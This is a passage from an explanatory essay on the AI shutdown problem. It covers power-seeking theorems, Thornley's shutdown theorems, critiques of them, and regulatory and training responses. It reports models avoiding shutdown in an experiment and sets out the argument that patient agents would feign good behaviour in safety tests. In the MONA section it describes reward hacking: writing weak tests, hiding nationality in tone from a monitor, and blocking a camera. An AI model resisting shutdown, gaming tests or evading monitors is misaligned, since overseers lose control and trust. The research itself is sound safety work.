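Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds at every γ, but few environments meet its conditions because one branch must contain an exact copy of the other branch's options, including their timing. The example doesn't qualify because the agent reaches the shutdown state in one step and the rooms in two. It would qualify if the agent could also stay at the junction for ever. Average reward doesn't depend on the steps along the way, so only the final destinations have to match. This is why their most widely applicable result concerns average-optimal policies.

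The *power* of a state is the best normalised value attainable from the next step onwards, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2 and the junction has power 3/4, the expected highest of three draws. But going to the more powerful state isn't always better. In one example, the agent can go to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, and the first choice is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is usually a detour.

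#### Average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal agents

Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem about average reward does not automatically apply to discounted agents with γ close to 1. Suppose the junction has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. All four destinations then have a gain of 0, so shutdown is average-optimal. A Blackwell-optimal agent stays on, because it collects the junction's reward on the way to its destination.

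Turner proves that average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal agents can disagree about where to end up only if two destinations tie for the highest average reward. Exact ties have probability zero when rewards come from a continuous distribution, so the theorem for average-optimal policies extends to Blackwell-optimal policies for almost all reward functions. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the rewards, as with any Blackwell threshold.

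### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley approaches the problem through an agent's preferences in *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024). The aim is an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad explains the first theorem and its conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

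The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, the theorem states that it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
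- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans by backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and working back from them.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

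Under these conditions, the three actions offer the same two prospects at different odds, and the agent picks the best odds.

The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. If it can rank every pair of outcomes, it has no preference only when the two prospects are exactly tied. Any small improvement to either prospect would break the tie, so such an agent would be neutral about the button only by coincidence.

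Thornley also proves that patience trades off against willingness to be shut down: the more patient the agent, the higher the costs it will accept to influence the button. The opening example shows how fast the price rises. If the agent can lower the chance of a press from g to f, this is worth

(g − f) × γ/(1−γ)

Lowering the chance of shutdown by one percentage point is worth 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and about 10 at γ = 0.999. This calculation holds only if the agent prefers running to being off and is willing to give up reward now for reward later.

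#### Penalties and incomplete preferences

A designer could drop the last condition and make the agent dislike tampering. In the opening example, a one-time penalty of 1,000 deters the agent at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.9999, where staying on is worth 9,999. A penalty of more than 1 at every later step would work at any γ, because its total grows with the horizon as fast as the value of staying on.

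Another option is to rank obedience above any amount of ordinary reward. Utilities with this kind of ranking are called non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for them. It models shutdown as a game between a person and an AI assistant, and requires that the assistant always have a better option than blocking a shutdown instruction.

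A third option is to give up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one is made better. Thorstad describes experiments from 2026 in which Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grids. The agents collected coins and could extend the game by pressing a button. After training, they chose between the available lengths almost at random, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

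Thorstad objects that this behaviour can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 100. An agent that chooses the length by tossing a coin collects 50.5 on average, and the gap between this average and the best long run grows without limit as the long run improves. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares the agent only with the best policy for the same length, differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

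### From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality. Its results apply to any procedure that chooses based only on the expected utility of outcomes, and to many others that can be steered from one outcome to another by changing their settings. If a training method can direct an agent to any of the three rooms as easily as to shutdown, most of the method's settings will still produce an agent that stays on.

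This does not establish which settings training will produce. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that we can learn little about any particular agent by counting rearranged rewards. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of rearranged values that favour crime, but it hardly makes a decent person more likely to commit one.

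Thorstad also gives a counterexample, Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state in the earlier graph with 97 harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. By the same counting argument, 97 per cent of arrangements now favour entering Dreamland under average reward. If the argument were a reliable guide to behaviour, designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states. Replying that a sensible agent would value all 97 states about equally means giving up the assumption that all arrangements are equally plausible, and the original argument that agents avoid shutdown depends on that assumption too.

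Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some arrangements are more likely than others. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful incentives.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the argument. As Thorstad explains, they treat all reward functions that fit the agent's training as equally likely. They consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to other states it never visited in training. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training data equally well. Under this new function, shutdown is not optimal if γ is high enough.

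Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because none appeared in its training.

These objections are convincing reasons not to use the theorems to estimate how likely a trained agent is to resist shutdown. The opening calculation still applies to any agent that prefers running to being off and weighs later rewards against immediate losses.

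#### When the agent has reason to accept shutdown

An agent might also prefer to shut down when someone asks it to. Thorstad points out that Thornley's first theorem concerns what the agent prefers before any request, and that a request is evidence that continuing could do harm. Suppose the agent normally earns 1 per step, but after a request it assigns probability p to losing 9 per step if it continues. Its expected reward per step is 1 − 10p, so it should accept shutdown if p is above 10 per cent.

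This cut-off is the same at every γ, so a patient agent needs no stronger evidence than an impatient one to accept shutdown. Once p exceeds 10 per cent, the patient agent will give up more reward than the impatient one to make sure that it shuts down. But if p is only 5 per cent, the agent still expects a reward of 0.5 per step, and at γ = 0.999 it would give up to about 500 in reward to stay on. The argument also requires that the agent treat harm to people as a loss. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects advanced agents to lack such concern needs to argue for that separately.

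Experiments in which current models avoid shutdown do not establish that patience is the cause. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The models may have been trying only to finish the assigned problems, which requires no concern for the distant future.

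### Regulating long-term planners

One response is to restrict agents that plan far ahead. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that long-term planning agents, whether or not they learn by reinforcement, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

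They propose a ban instead of safety tests because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. The opening calculation suggests one reason. If an agent can keep running only by passing a test, behaving well during the test is another one-time sacrifice. At γ = 0.999, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step would give up almost 999 units of reward to pass, whatever it planned to do afterwards. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of later behaviour when the agent is more patient.

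Such a law would need a definition of "long-term", and the discount factor does not provide one. The same γ can mean a horizon of 100 words or 100 days, and the γ used in training may not match the patience a finished model shows. There is also no horizon below which the incentive disappears. Even at γ = 0.5, the agent in the opening example would give up as much as 1 unit of reward to stay on. *Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent can carry out autonomously.

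### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Developers could instead train agents not to plan for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe a method of this kind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training reinforces the action with the highest

immediate reward + overseer's approval

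The overseer's approval of an action is an estimate of how much that action will help later. Training ignores all later rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so any foresight the agent learns in training comes from the overseer.

At γ = 0, staying on is worth γ/(1−γ) = 0 to the agent in the opening example. Preventing shutdown would benefit the agent only if the overseer's approval for doing so exceeded the reward the agent gave up to do it.

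Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look good.

#### Three experiments

The experiments test *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. None of them involves shutdown. In each experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same feedback at every step.

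In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code. (The researchers had first prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it.)

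In the second, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. MONA's score was about the best possible without that information, and the same change hardly affected it.

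The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended.

The researchers also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval in the grid. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a horizon longer than one step to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

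#### What the overseer must not use

The approval has to depend on whether an action looks like a good idea, not on how it turns out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the result of that decision determined the approval for the first step. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

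MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The method stops reinforcement learning from rewarding long-term aims, but it does not remove those that a model has acquired in some other way.

#### The cost in performance

Because MONA ignores later rewards, it will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary training. This is an advantage when the measured reward is wrong, as in the three experiments, but a loss when it is right. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

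*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* describes its method as probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommends better monitoring first. MONA is meant for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. For those systems, how much performance MONA sacrifices depends on how much the overseer already knows. On the coin-flip staircase, for example, where even an agent with γ = 0.99999 is too impatient to climb, a MONA agent would start climbing at once, but only if the overseer knew about the reward at the top.
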